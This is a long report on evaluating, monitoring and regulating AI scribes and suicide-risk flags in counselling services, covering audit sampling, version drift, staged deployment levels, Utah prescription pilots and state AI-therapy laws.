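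A system can work badly for one group even when its overall results are good, so a service should report results separately by language, dialect, age, gender and diagnosis. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists scribes' ability to transcribe different accents among the questions that still need research.

Thomas and colleagues included only female users, who made up more than 85% of krisenchat's contacts. One reason they give is that suicidal behaviour and ways of communicating differ between the sexes in adolescence. Choosing one group for that reason is sensible in a small study, but the same differences are a good reason not to rely on its results for boys.

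According to Yang and Ha, the Korean summary model's developers left out the control group when they built and tested it, so all 139 test summaries were about clients in the depression, anxiety or addiction groups. A model that has only summarised such sessions might well describe ordinary grief as a symptom. A service with many clients who have no diagnosis would need to check the model's summaries of their sessions for overdiagnostic wording.

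The sample-size problem is much worse for small groups. If a tenth of clients speak a regional dialect, 3,000 sessions will include about six risk cases from that group. Catching all six would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%. Scripted sessions with dialect speakers can at least reveal gross failures, and services with similar clients could pool their results.

A good result in one language or service is weak evidence for another. "An AI tool that works in one hospital may not work in another," said Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, in Adelaide University's statement. Tests on English transcripts can't show whether a system understands how Korean speakers hint at suicide. Results varied even within the Gold Coast hospital service. Doctors in fields such as endocrinology changed the scribe's notes more, because they relied on the patient's earlier records and the scribe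 had only the conversation. A counsellor who has seen a client for two years also relies on earlier records.

### Reporting guidelines

Researchers have agreed on checklists of what a study of clinical AI should report. Three of them apply to counselling tools:

- TRIPOD+AI covers models that diagnose or predict. It asks where the data came from, who judged the outcome and how, why the sample was large enough, how well calibrated the model was and whether it did worse for some groups.
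- TRIPOD-LLM adapts this to language models. It adds such things as the exact model version, the prompts and how people judged the output.
- DECIDE-AI covers small live studies, such as a supervised pilot. It asks who the users were, what training they had, how far they followed the system's advice, and what errors and harms occurred.

A study can follow a checklist and still describe a bad system, but the checklist lets a buyer see how bad the system is.

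No published counselling tool appears to meet all three. Thomas and colleagues come closest for risk detection. They say they followed TRIPOD-AI, and they report the model, the prompts, confidence intervals and the psychologists' agreement. They also cite CONSORT-AI, which is for randomised trials, although their study was not randomised. The Korean classifiers fall well short because their documentation gives only accuracy.

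Talkspace's study is far larger, with more than 286,000 notes, but it provides little evidence of whether the notes were accurate. The researchers never opened the therapy transcripts, which protected clients but prevented them from comparing notes with sessions. Five of the company's clinicians assessed the tool against a list of things a good note should contain, such as a diagnosis and treatment goals. The only other evidence of quality comes from therapists' ratings. About 98% of these were a thumbs-up, but therapists rated only about 11% of the notes.

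### Trials in mental health care

Prospective trials of clinical AI are rare. Of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States, 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, according to an analysis reported by HealthDay (2026). In mental health care, one randomised trial has tested a tool that drafts therapists' notes. *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions* (Sadeh-Sharvit, 2023) reports on 47 adults with depression or anxiety at a community clinic in Missouri. For two months, 23 saw therapists who used a platform from Eleos Health, and 24 had the clinic's usual therapy.

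| Outcome | Eleos | Usual therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions attended in two months | 5.24 | 3.14 |
| Depression score, start to end (out of 27) | 9.10 to 6.00 | 8.38 to 6.70 |
| Anxiety score, start to end (out of 21) | 8.30 to 5.88 | 7.63 to 7.00 |
| Time until the therapist filed the note | 14 hours | 69 hours |
| Length of the note | 263 words | 318 words |

The trial doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that therapy with the platform was more effective. The difference in symptom change between the groups was not statistically significant, and only 16 clients in each group supplied outcome data. Clients in both groups were equally satisfied. More seriously, therapists could choose which group to join, so the more organised or enthusiastic ones may have chosen the new technology, and their clients might have attended more sessions even without it. Two of the paper's authors work for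 Eleos.

Even if the benefit was real, the notes may have contributed little to it. The platform also showed therapists how much they were using evidence-based techniques, along with graphs of their clients' questionnaire scores. Either of these could have improved the therapy.

The most believable result is that notes were filed faster, because having a draft should save time. (The paper reports a test statistic of −0.73 for this difference, which would not be significant, but its averages and spreads imply about −7.) The trial checked the notes for grammatical mistakes and required parts. It did not compare them with the sessions, so it can't show whether the shorter notes were concise or left things out.

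*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* compared notes from matched primary care visits with an AI scribe, a human scribe or no scribe. The AI-written notes recorded more psychiatric symptoms. But 14% of the visits with an AI scribe led to a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a mental health referral, compared with 17% of the other visits, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment*. The matching may have missed differences between the patients, so the scribe was not necessarily the cause. Still, a service that checked only its notes would have counted the extra symptoms as an improvement and missed the lower rate of diagnosis and treatment.

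No prospective trial in mental health care appears to have tested risk flags drawn from recorded sessions. The Vanderbilt trial is the closest, but its model used health records and its patients were in neurology clinics.

General medicine offers a better design for both kinds of tool. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to neither, and balanced the groups for burnout and the time physicians already spent on notes. A group of counselling services could assign its counsellors this way. Clinicians who don't know which notes were written with a model's help could then compare a sample from each group with the recordings.

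## Monitoring and the criteria for wider use

Between December 2024 and February 2025, 79 clinicians at Hawaii Pacific Health, a medical group with 70 clinics, produced more than 25,600 notes with an ambient scribe. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that the same clinicians checked the notes, auditing their own before filing them and rating 494 in a survey. The ratings cover about 2% of the notes, and a clinician who overlooked an omission when signing a note would not have reported it in the survey either.

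The pilot gives a reason to be wary of self-assessment. Before it, 32% of the clinicians said they spent eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards 8% said so. Logs from the record system showed a much smaller change. Heavy users of the scribe, who should have saved the most time, spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes. Their work outside normal hours fell by less than four minutes a day, a drop that could be due to chance. Clinicians who misjudge their working hours this badly may also misjudge what a note leaves out.

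*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a programme that tracked documentation time and burnout over 8,527 visits with a scribe, but did not measure whether the notes were accurate or complete. It argues that quality checks cannot wait for later audits or users' complaints. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools* asks services to keep auditing accuracy and fairness after launch, and says that this monitoring is limited even for regulated products.

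### What to count

A counselling service needs at least six measures, and each can mislead.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed risk | Sessions where a reviewer finds risk that the system did not flag or the draft left out | Nobody finds it in sessions that nobody rereads |
| False flags | Share of flags that a clinician's assessment does not bear out | Rises when risk becomes rarer among clients |
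| Edits and rejections | Share of drafts that counsellors change or discard, sorted by type of change | Falls when drafts improve, but also when counsellors stop reading |
| Time to escalation | Time from the end of the session to the first contact with the client | An average hides the one client who waited all weekend |
| Review time | Minutes between opening a draft and signing it | A draft can be open on screen while the counsellor makes tea |
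| Complaints and incidents | Reports from clients and staff, including near misses | Most clients never read their notes, so they cannot complain about them |

To interpret the false-flag figure, a service also has to track how common risk is among its clients. Otherwise staff may blame the software for a change in who comes for help.

Services also need to measure review time locally. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis in which scribes moderately reduced documentation work, but the results varied considerably between studies, most of which were weak.

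### Fewer edits

Suppose that 30% of drafts contain an error when a service launches its scribe, and that counsellors correct two thirds of the faulty drafts. They edit 20% of all drafts, and 10% enter the record with an error. Six months later, they are editing only 10%. Two quite different things could have happened. (The figures are invented, and they assume that counsellors edit only to correct errors.)

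| | Drafts with an error | Faulty drafts corrected | Drafts edited | Signed notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 30% | Two thirds | 20% | 10% |
| Drafts have improved | 15% | Two thirds | 10% | 5% |
| Counsellors have become less careful | 30% | One third | 10% | 20% |

The two services have the same edit rate, but the second has four times as many faulty notes in its records, so a manager who looked only at edits would think both were doing equally well.

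The planted errors described earlier can distinguish the two cases because they show what share of errors counsellors catch. So can a second clinician who compares a sample of signed notes with their transcripts. In Hawaii, clinicians left 21.1% of the rated notes unedited, and without such a check nobody can tell how many of those needed no changes.

A high edit rate does not prove that review was careful. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system that interviews patients and writes notes for a supervising doctor. The doctors often edited the notes, and across the groups they supervised, they saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances. But independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits. Some edits may only have shortened the notes, since the system wrote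 much wordier notes than human clinicians did.

Services should therefore record what counsellors change. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that the usual similarity scores don't show this. Restoring a missing remark about suicide and replacing "utilised" with "used" are both edits, but only the first shows that a draft was dangerous. Editing also differs between clinicians, according to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, so the editing rate can rise because a service has hired people who edit more.

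### Looking for missed risk

Missed risk is the hardest measure to obtain because the cases are hidden among sessions that look safe. In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, the system flags 116 and leaves 884 unflagged, including 2 in which it has missed a client at risk. Suppose a supervisor picks 100 of the 884 at random and reads the transcripts. The chance that neither missed case is among them is

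(784 ÷ 884) × (783 ÷ 883) ≈ 0.79.

The first fraction is the chance that one case falls among the 784 sessions she doesn't read, and the second is the chance that the other does too. At 20 minutes a transcript, she will read for about 33 hours and have a four in five chance of finding neither case. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would need to read 686 transcripts, which would take about 229 hours.

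Even if an audit of 100 transcripts finds no missed risk, the system could plausibly have missed risk in as many as 24 of the unflagged sessions. Repeating the audit reduces this uncertainty slowly. If the system misses two cases every month, a year of monthly audits still has about a 6% chance of finding none of them. By then, the service will have read 1,200 transcripts and the system will have missed 24 cases.

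Targeted sampling finds missed cases faster. The supervisor reads unflagged sessions in which missed risk is more likely, such as sessions with clients who have harmed themselves before or sessions that scored just below the cutoff for a flag. If each missed case has a 50% chance of being among the 100 sessions she selects, she has a 75% chance of finding at least one, compared with 21% for a random audit. But she can't use the result to estimate how much risk the system misses overall, and because she reads only sessions where she already expects risk, she won't select one in which a client with no history gives a single indirect hint.

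Incident review starts from something that has gone wrong, such as a complaint or an emergency admission, and works back through the transcript, the draft, the flags and the counsellor's edits. It is the only one of these methods that begins with what happened to a client, and it can show which step failed. However, it comes too late for that client, and it depends on the records being kept. The Hawaii scribe's vendor deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days, so reviewers could not trace a mistake discovered later than that. Near misses provide earlier warnings if staff can report them easily. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) uses feedback from scribe users in this way.

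A service can also run whole scripted sessions with known risks through the live system each month. This gives quick results because nobody has to search for the cases, and it is particularly good for detecting sudden changes. However, invented sessions may be too easy. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios containing details that scribes tend to mishandle. Only 18.3% of the resulting notes had a confirmed error, compared with 43.4% of the notes from recorded consultations between British doctors and actors, where the conversation was ordinary and rambling.

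With 33 hours a month for audits, a service might read 70 targeted sessions and 30 random ones, or 360 random sessions a year. If none of those 360 contained missed risk, the rate among unflagged sessions would probably be below about 0.8%, or 7 sessions a month. This estimate holds only if the system stays the same all year.

### Drift and new versions

Drift is a change in how well a system performs over time, and it can happen even if the software hasn't changed. For example, a counselling centre that starts taking referrals from schools will have clients who talk about suicide in slang that was rare in testing. The system may fail to flag most of the teenagers at risk while its overall performance figures barely change. Reporting results by client group every few months, rather than only before launch, gives the centre the best chance of noticing the problem.

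A supplier's update can suddenly change how well a scribe performs. The scribe's speech recognition, language model, instructions to the model, note template and cutoff for raising a flag can each change separately. A new language model may write better notes on average and still handle suicidal remarks differently. A small change to the template could bring back invented answers under the risk heading, yet the supplier may not consider it a new version.

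Test results apply only to the model version that was tested. Suppose the old version flagged 54 of 60 sessions with known risk, and the new version also flags 54 of them. Sensitivity is 90% both times, but the new version may have missed six sessions that the old one caught. The service would have to review those six to find out whether they had something in common, such as a client's regional accent.

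TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who calls a related danger "scope creep". After a customer adopts an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it received at the start.

Version locking means that the supplier keeps every part of the system fixed until the service agrees to a change. The contract should require notice of updates and a version number for each part, and the software should store those numbers with every draft. But Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three commercial scribes they audited. They could only date the notes, most of which came from August 2026 and the rest from June. Without version identifiers, a service may not know that its scribe has changed.

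Retesting should start with a fixed set of past and scripted sessions, which the service runs through the old and new versions. If the new version does no worse on sessions involving risk, it can run alongside the old one for a few weeks before counsellors see its drafts. The service should withhold some of the test sessions from the supplier, who might otherwise adjust the system until it passed them.

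Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one causes trouble. The supplier must still have the old version available, and the service must be able to find every note that the faulty version drafted. Restoring the software does not correct those notes, so someone has to recheck them and add dated corrections, since the law may prohibit changing a signed entry.

Locking prompts also has drawbacks. In the NHS pilot described earlier, the supplier had to validate and test changes to the integrated scribe's prompts and templates, and some primary care staff gave up on the scribe partly because it was hard to modify. Clinicians wanted to adjust their own prompts, but their organisation had to approve the wording first. Cresswell and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each specialty gets a few validated templates that clinicians can alter within limits. Counselling services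 could let staff change the order and length of sections but lock the instructions about risk, because if every counsellor could rewrite the whole prompt, the service would have to test a separate version for each of them.

### Five levels of use

Yang and Ha divide the use of AI in counselling into five deployment levels. A service moves up only when it has the evidence for the next level and a named person or body authorises the move. Each level in use also has a stop rule, a condition for suspending the system.

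| Level | Permitted use | Evidence needed to enter | Who authorises it | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Offline research | Analysis of past data and testing, with no output to clients or records | Permission to use the data | Study lead | Stop if identifiers or restricted data are exposed |
| 1. Supervised internal pilot | Draft summaries or safety checks that a clinician reviews | Locked model version, working safety gate, trained reviewers, audit log | Clinical owner and governance lead | Stop if high-risk omissions or unsupported content recur |
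| 2. Limited decision support pilot | Restricted help with triage or documentation, which a clinician must confirm | Local results for sensitivity, specificity, error rates, calibration, review burden and escalation | The institution's AI or clinical governance body | Suspend if gate failures exceed "local tolerance" or escalation is incomplete |
| 3. Routine supervised use | Routine documentation or decision support, with monitoring | Stable performance, "acceptable" review burden, a process for resolving errors, user training, periodic revalidation | Formal institutional approval | Stop if drift, unsafe output or an incident review indicates "unacceptable risk" |
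| 4. Autonomous use | Output affects records or decisions without human confirmation | Not recommended on current evidence | Nobody | None, because use is not authorised |

Yang and Ha advise institutions to begin at level 0 or 1, but many practitioners have not done so. A therapist who subscribes to an AI scribe and uses it with every client starts at level 3, without any of the evidence for wider use.

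The levels are a sensible sequence, but the conditions for moving between them are too vague to enforce. To enter level 2, a service must report its system's sensitivity, but no minimum applies. A system that caught 30% of clients at risk would qualify if the service measured that rate properly. The criteria also set no limits on review burden or the number of gate failures.

The stop rules are also uneven. Read literally, the level 1 rule would end most pilots within days, because "recur" could mean happening twice and the screening rules flagged unsupported content in 41% of the Korean summaries. The level 2 rule might never take effect, because it depends on exceeding a tolerance that the service may not have set. Level 1 also requires a locked version, but it is unclear from the criteria whether a service must go back a level after an update.

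Yang and Ha leave the numbers out because they want local leaders to set thresholds and stop rules before routine use. A crisis line does need different ones from a student counselling centre, and there is little evidence for choosing a national figure. But a service that sets its limits after seeing the pilot results will tend to judge them acceptable, particularly if it has already paid for the software, so it should write the numbers down before the pilot begins.

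This example shows what one criterion for moving from level 1 to level 2 could look like. Nobody has validated its thresholds.

- To enter level 2: the service assembles 60 sessions involving current risk that nobody used to adjust the system. Two clinicians read each transcript, without seeing the draft, and write down the risk content that a note must include. The locked version may leave out or minimise that content in no more than 3 of the 60 drafts.
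- To stop: after entry, a supervisor checks the draft from every session in which a counsellor or the system has recognised current risk. If 4 or more of any consecutive batch of 20 leave out or minimise the risk, the service suspends AI drafting that day and counsellors write their own notes until the system has passed the entry test again.

A system that omits risk content 2% of the time would have about a 97% chance of passing the entry test. The chance would be about 65% for a system that omits it 5% of the time, and about 6% for one that omits it 12% of the time. The test is therefore good at keeping out bad systems, but it also rejects some fairly good ones.

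The stop rule has the opposite weakness. If the true omission rate is 5%, a batch of 20 will trigger it by chance less than 2% of the time. If an update raises the rate to 20%, each batch has only a 59% chance of triggering it, and a service with 1,000 sessions a month would need about a month to fill a batch. Planted sessions could give an earlier warning. The criterion covers only drafts, so flags would need a separate test. It also uses only sessions in which somebody recognised the risk, so it doesn't cover clients whose risk everyone missed.

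### Utah's numbers

Utah has set thresholds of this kind for psychiatric prescriptions. The state, which can temporarily relax its rules so that companies can test AI, has agreed to let the virtual clinic Legion Health use AI to renew prescriptions for stable patients. The AI cannot start a drug, change a dose, or renew controlled drugs or antipsychotics. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it must pass the case to a clinician if the patient asks for one or if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

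Review becomes lighter in three phases. A clinician checks each of the first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives anything, and the rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98%. Clinicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, they check a random sample every month. Legion must also send the state monthly reports on agreement, complaints and harm. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported in early December that the company still planned to start by the end of the year, so the scheme has no results yet.

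The thresholds are much clearer than "local tolerance" because anyone can work out that a fifth disagreement in the first 250 cases means failure. A system could still pass by chance, since with four disagreements in 250 the true rate could be as high as about 3.6%. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has a 29% chance of never appearing in the first 1,250, and after that clinicians review only a sample. The agreement rate also gives a trivial disagreement the same weight as a potentially fatal one.

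In an earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic since January 2026, the agreement rate depends on what counts as agreement. TechTarget reports that over the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. If those requests counted as disagreements, Doctronic would fall well short of Legion's first threshold, though it covers a far wider range of drugs. The physicians also judged each case on information the AI had gathered, so they might have agreed with it even if it had failed to ask about a side effect, much as a counsellor can approve a summary that leaves something out.

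These physicians worked for Doctronic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the state has started an independent review. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that Utah has since added outside evaluators to its scheme. A counselling service that moves up a level should likewise have someone other than the supplier check the figures.

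Escalation times should be defined as precisely as accuracy. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion's urgent reviews are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, and a request made on Friday afternoon could wait until Wednesday. A limit in clock hours would be safer for a counselling service.

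The biggest difference from Yang and Ha's scheme, whose level 3 still requires a clinician to confirm every output however well the system has performed, is that Utah's phases are meant to end with an AI that acts alone in most cases. Critics object to this goal. Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warns of a path on which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous", and the state's medical licensing board asked for Doctronic's pilot to stop. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

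### Whether any note should file itself

Supporters of level 4 would at first let software file only low-risk notes, meaning drafts from unflagged sessions that also pass the safety gate. In the example service, that could be as many as 884 drafts a month. Skipping a five-minute review of each would free about 74 hours, enough for 88 more fifty-minute sessions.

This is a serious benefit where clients cannot find a counsellor. The Utah Department of Commerce says shortages leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to behavioural healthcare. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). On this view, a cautious rule about notes also harms people on waiting lists, and incident reports do not record that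 harm.

Supporters can also point out that human review is a weak safeguard. If a hurried counsellor catches only a third of the errors, the service might prevent more harm by letting routine notes through without review and spending the time saved on targeted audits. Human notes are imperfect too, and in the small comparison by Memon and colleagues, the AI's notes scored slightly higher overall.

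Average quality is the wrong measure for automatic filing, because the danger comes from the rare note that is badly wrong. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a heart clinic where the draft for a patient who had mentioned cancer treatment said "Advice: continue chemotherapy". A cardiologist would never have given that advice, and a clinician caught the error only by reading the draft.

The 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues gives reason to doubt that routine notes are safe. Under their strict standard, 31.3% of notes had at least one confirmed error. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said aloud that an examination was impossible, but the note still contained a section describing the rash. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* reports that hallucinations were rare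 in the evaluation of nearly 13,000 sentences mentioned earlier, but nearly half of those hallucinations were clinically major.

The first months of Doctronic's pilot look more reassuring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. But a licensed practitioner had to authorise every renewal, so the record supports supervised use and cannot show what would happen without supervision. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's acne treatment pilot is due to remove advance review after only 100 patients, which may provide more direct evidence. The likely harms of acne treatment are redness and peeling, so even good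 results would provide little evidence about counselling.

The hardest problem for automatic filing is deciding which notes are low-risk. A session counts as low-risk if the software detects no risk in it, so the two clients whose risk it missed would be among the 884. Their notes would go straight into the record, and the counsellors, who might have remembered what those clients said, would never see the drafts. Stricter checks would catch some of these cases but could also remove most of the saving, since only 12 of the 139 Korean summaries triggered no rule.

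On present evidence, the case against automatic filing is stronger for notes that describe what a client said than for entries such as a cancelled appointment or a change of room. A service could let software file these administrative entries, but an ordinary booking system can do that without a language model.

Even if the error rate fell, responsibility for errors would remain unsettled. Utah's agreement with Legion does not waive liability if a patient is harmed, but Mello considers Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's accountability for errors. Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name although no person writes them. An automatically filed counselling note would presumably carry the counsellor's name too, and she would have to answer for it without having read it.

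## Law, regulation and professional duty

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, allows licensed professionals to use AI only if they keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". A counsellor may therefore let AI draft her notes, but she is responsible for everything in them, whether or not she has read it. The Act also forbids professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", which may rule out software that flags suicide risk.

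### Notes in Illinois

The Act lists "preparing and maintaining client records, including therapy notes" as supplementary support, which means help that is neither administrative nor therapeutic communication. Therapeutic communication is any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that aims to diagnose, treat or address a person's mental health concerns. A scribe that drafts a note for the counsellor does not interact with the client in this way.

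A summary written for the client is a harder case. Szoke, Pridgen and Held (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054*, ask whether a summary that includes the week's homework, such as recording one difficult thought a day, is therapeutic communication, and whether the answer changes if the software only repeats the therapist's words. A counsellor can avoid the problem by writing the homework part herself.

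If a session is recorded or transcribed, the client must first be told in writing that the therapist will use AI and for what specific purpose, and must agree in writing. Accepting a company's general terms of use does not count as consent. A therapist who types her own rough notes into a model after an unrecorded session does not need this consent, but privacy law still limits what she may send to the company.

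The Act's definition of a licensed professional includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and psychiatric nurses but not physicians, so a psychiatrist and a psychologist in the same clinic may face different rules for the same software. The Act also exempts religious counselling and peer support.

### Whether a flag detects a mental state

The Act bars professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic communication with clients, produce treatment plans or recommendations without their review and approval, or detect emotions or mental states. The ban on detection has no exception for output that a professional reviews and approves, so professionals can't assume that checking a flag, or getting the client's consent to it, makes the flag legal.

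Whether a system is legal may depend largely on how it works. The Korean depression classifier described earlier processes a transcript and outputs a 1 for depression, which seems clearly to be detecting a mental state. A keyword list that highlights "kill myself" arguably detects only words. A language model that infers hopelessness from "they'd all manage better without me" is closer to the classifier. On this reading, systems that handle indirect remarks better are more likely to be illegal.

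There are good arguments for reading the Act more narrowly. Its stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI, and a flag that prompts a licensed counsellor to ask a question does not replace her. The Act also allows AI to write therapy notes, which can hardly avoid mentioning how clients feel. If recording that a client "reports feeling hopeless" counted as detecting a mental state, AI could write almost none of these notes.

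Even so, the narrower reading requires a counsellor to add a limit that the ban on detection does not contain. Lawmakers used "independent" when they banned therapeutic decisions by AI, and could have used it again for detection. Szoke and colleagues put software that alerts therapists to possible self-harm remarks in a "gray area". They think it may be permissible if it is clearly supplementary and a clinician reviews it, but they do not claim the Act settles the matter.

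The ban could also affect notes. A scribe can probably record a feeling the client described without breaking Illinois law, but it may break the law if it infers the client's mood from the conversation, as the Dubai scribe did when it wrote "euphoric", even if the inference is correct.

A safety gate has the same difficulty, because it must recognise a suicidal remark in the transcript before it can detect that the draft left it out. Illinois law could therefore allow a model that omits the remark but forbid the check that would detect the omission. A tool that lists every statement missing from the draft, without labelling any as a sign of risk, would be easier to defend, but it would give the counsellor much more to read.

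The regulator's announcement, IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), describes the Act as banning AI from therapeutic decision-making while allowing administrative and supplementary support. This description doesn't settle whether flags are allowed, because a flag informs a decision without making it. IDFPR can investigate any suspected violation, and fines can reach $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances (IDFPR, 2025). If each session counted as a separate violation, a counsellor who used an illegal flag in 25 sessions could face fines of up to $250,000. A cautious service would ask the regulator for a written answer before switching flags on.

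Szoke and colleagues point out that the Act has no explicit exemption for research, so even a silent trial of flags in Illinois could break the law, though no counsellor saw them. They want a way for tools with good evidence to become lawful, with requirements including at least two randomised trials or strong single-case studies, proof of no harm, and output that does what it should 80% to 100% of the time. For suicide risk, 80% is too low, because a system could meet it while mishandling one suicidal remark in five.

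### How Colorado changed the wording

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* started with similar wording, including a ban on detecting emotions or mental states. Lawmakers removed that ban, the most troublesome part, before the bill became law in June 2026.

| | Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| AI may prepare therapy notes | Yes | Yes |
| Professional's responsibility | All interactions, outputs and data use | Reviewing all outputs |
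| Analysing data to track clients' progress | Lists anonymised data, with review | Lists data of any kind, with review |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Banned | No specific ban |
| Consent to AI recording or transcription | In writing | In writing, with notice in advance |
| Client who refuses | No specific protection | Refusal cannot be a reason to deny therapy |
| Research | No explicit exemption | Exempt if a registered ethics board oversees it and the tool stays in the study |

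A flag is therefore much easier to defend in Colorado. The state still restricts AI use for diagnosis and treatment planning, so a professional would have to review and approve any recommendation that came with the flag. Colorado's approach shows that lawmakers can require consent and review without banning detection, though it does not bind Illinois.

In Colorado, one written consent covers later sessions unless the purpose or manner of use "materially changes". If a client agrees in September to let software transcribe her sessions and draft notes, and the service adds suicide-risk flags in January, it should ask for her consent again, because screening for suicide risk is a different purpose from drafting notes.

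The Colorado rules exempt professionals who use technology that provides any of a long list of services, including "therapeutic session summaries", if it does not diagnose or treat and clearly discloses that it is no substitute for clinical care. A scribe with a suitable disclaimer probably still needs consent and review, although a vendor could argue otherwise. The rest of the list consists mainly of aids for clients, such as journaling and breathing exercises, and the law deals with therapy notes and recording elsewhere. A service that relied on the exemption would be taking a considerable risk for the small benefit of not using a consent form.

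When the law took effect in August, Gretchen Rydin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that it "does not hamper licensed professionals' use of AI for administrative purposes", according to Digital Health Insights.

### Nevada, Utah and the newer laws

Nevada's AB 406, as quoted in NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*, requires a provider to "independently review the accuracy" of any report, data or other information that an AI system compiles, summarises, analyses or generates. This requires more than a signature, because a counsellor who approves a draft without comparing it with anything has not reviewed its accuracy. The wording is also broad enough to cover a flag that the system raises.

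It is less clear whether Nevada allows flags at all. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025), providers may not use AI in connection with providing care directly to a patient, but may use it for administrative support, including managing session notes. A regulator could treat a flag as part of the care even if the vendor considers it part of the notes. A provider who breaks the rules is guilty of unprofessional conduct and faces discipline.

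The Nevada Legislature's *AB406* requires the state's policy for schools to include a way for the responsible department to examine the accuracy and efficacy of any AI that staff use for therapy or counselling. Solo therapists have no such help in judging whether their AI scribes work.

Utah's March 2025 law applies to suppliers of mental health chatbots, according to HeplerBroom's *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*. Utah's therapists have a separate guidance letter for notes and flags, and it is more detailed than any of these statutes.

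The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026) lists Colorado, Maine and Tennessee as the states that followed in 2026. By November, Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) also counted Rhode Island and Vermont. According to Digital Health Insights, Vermont's law stops companies from offering mental health services through AI unless a professional provides the services or they are part of an approved research programme. A counsellor cannot tell from a chatbot ban whether her scribe needs written consent, so she also has to check her state's rules on records and recording.

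### When software becomes a medical device

Therapy laws mostly regulate how counsellors use software, while medical device laws mostly regulate the company that makes it. In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded from this definition some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, rather than having to rely mainly on the software.

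Under that condition, a flag that shows the counsellor her client's words is more likely to be excluded from the device category than the Korean classifier's bare 1 or 0. A scribe that only drafts notes makes no recommendation, so it is less likely to count as a device. A company's marketing can change this, because regulators take its claims as evidence of what the product is for. If the company advertises its scribe as a way to catch suicidal clients, the Food and Drug Administration is more likely to treat it as a device.

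NHS England sets a lower threshold in its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes. It considers a product that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation likely to be a medical device, whereas simple transcription may not be. The manufacturer of a medical device has to register it with Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and an NHS service should ask for proof of registration before buying. The guidance does not bind counsellors in private practice, but the manufacturer has the same duties whoever the customer is. Registration in the lowest risk class involves no independent test of accuracy, so it would not show that the scribe keeps suicidal remarks in its notes.

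### The European Union and South Korea

The EU's AI Act also restricts emotion recognition software, which it defines as systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's voice or face. The definition could cover software that detects despair in the sound of a client's voice, but it does not cover software that uses only the words in a transcript, a distinction Illinois does not make. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes most other uses as high-risk.

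Software that flags concerns in transcripts can still be high-risk under the EU's AI Act if it is a medical device. European device rules generally require an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and the Act treats AI in such devices as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Suppliers of ordinary AI scribes are likely to have lighter duties, unless they also intend the scribe to guide diagnosis or treatment.

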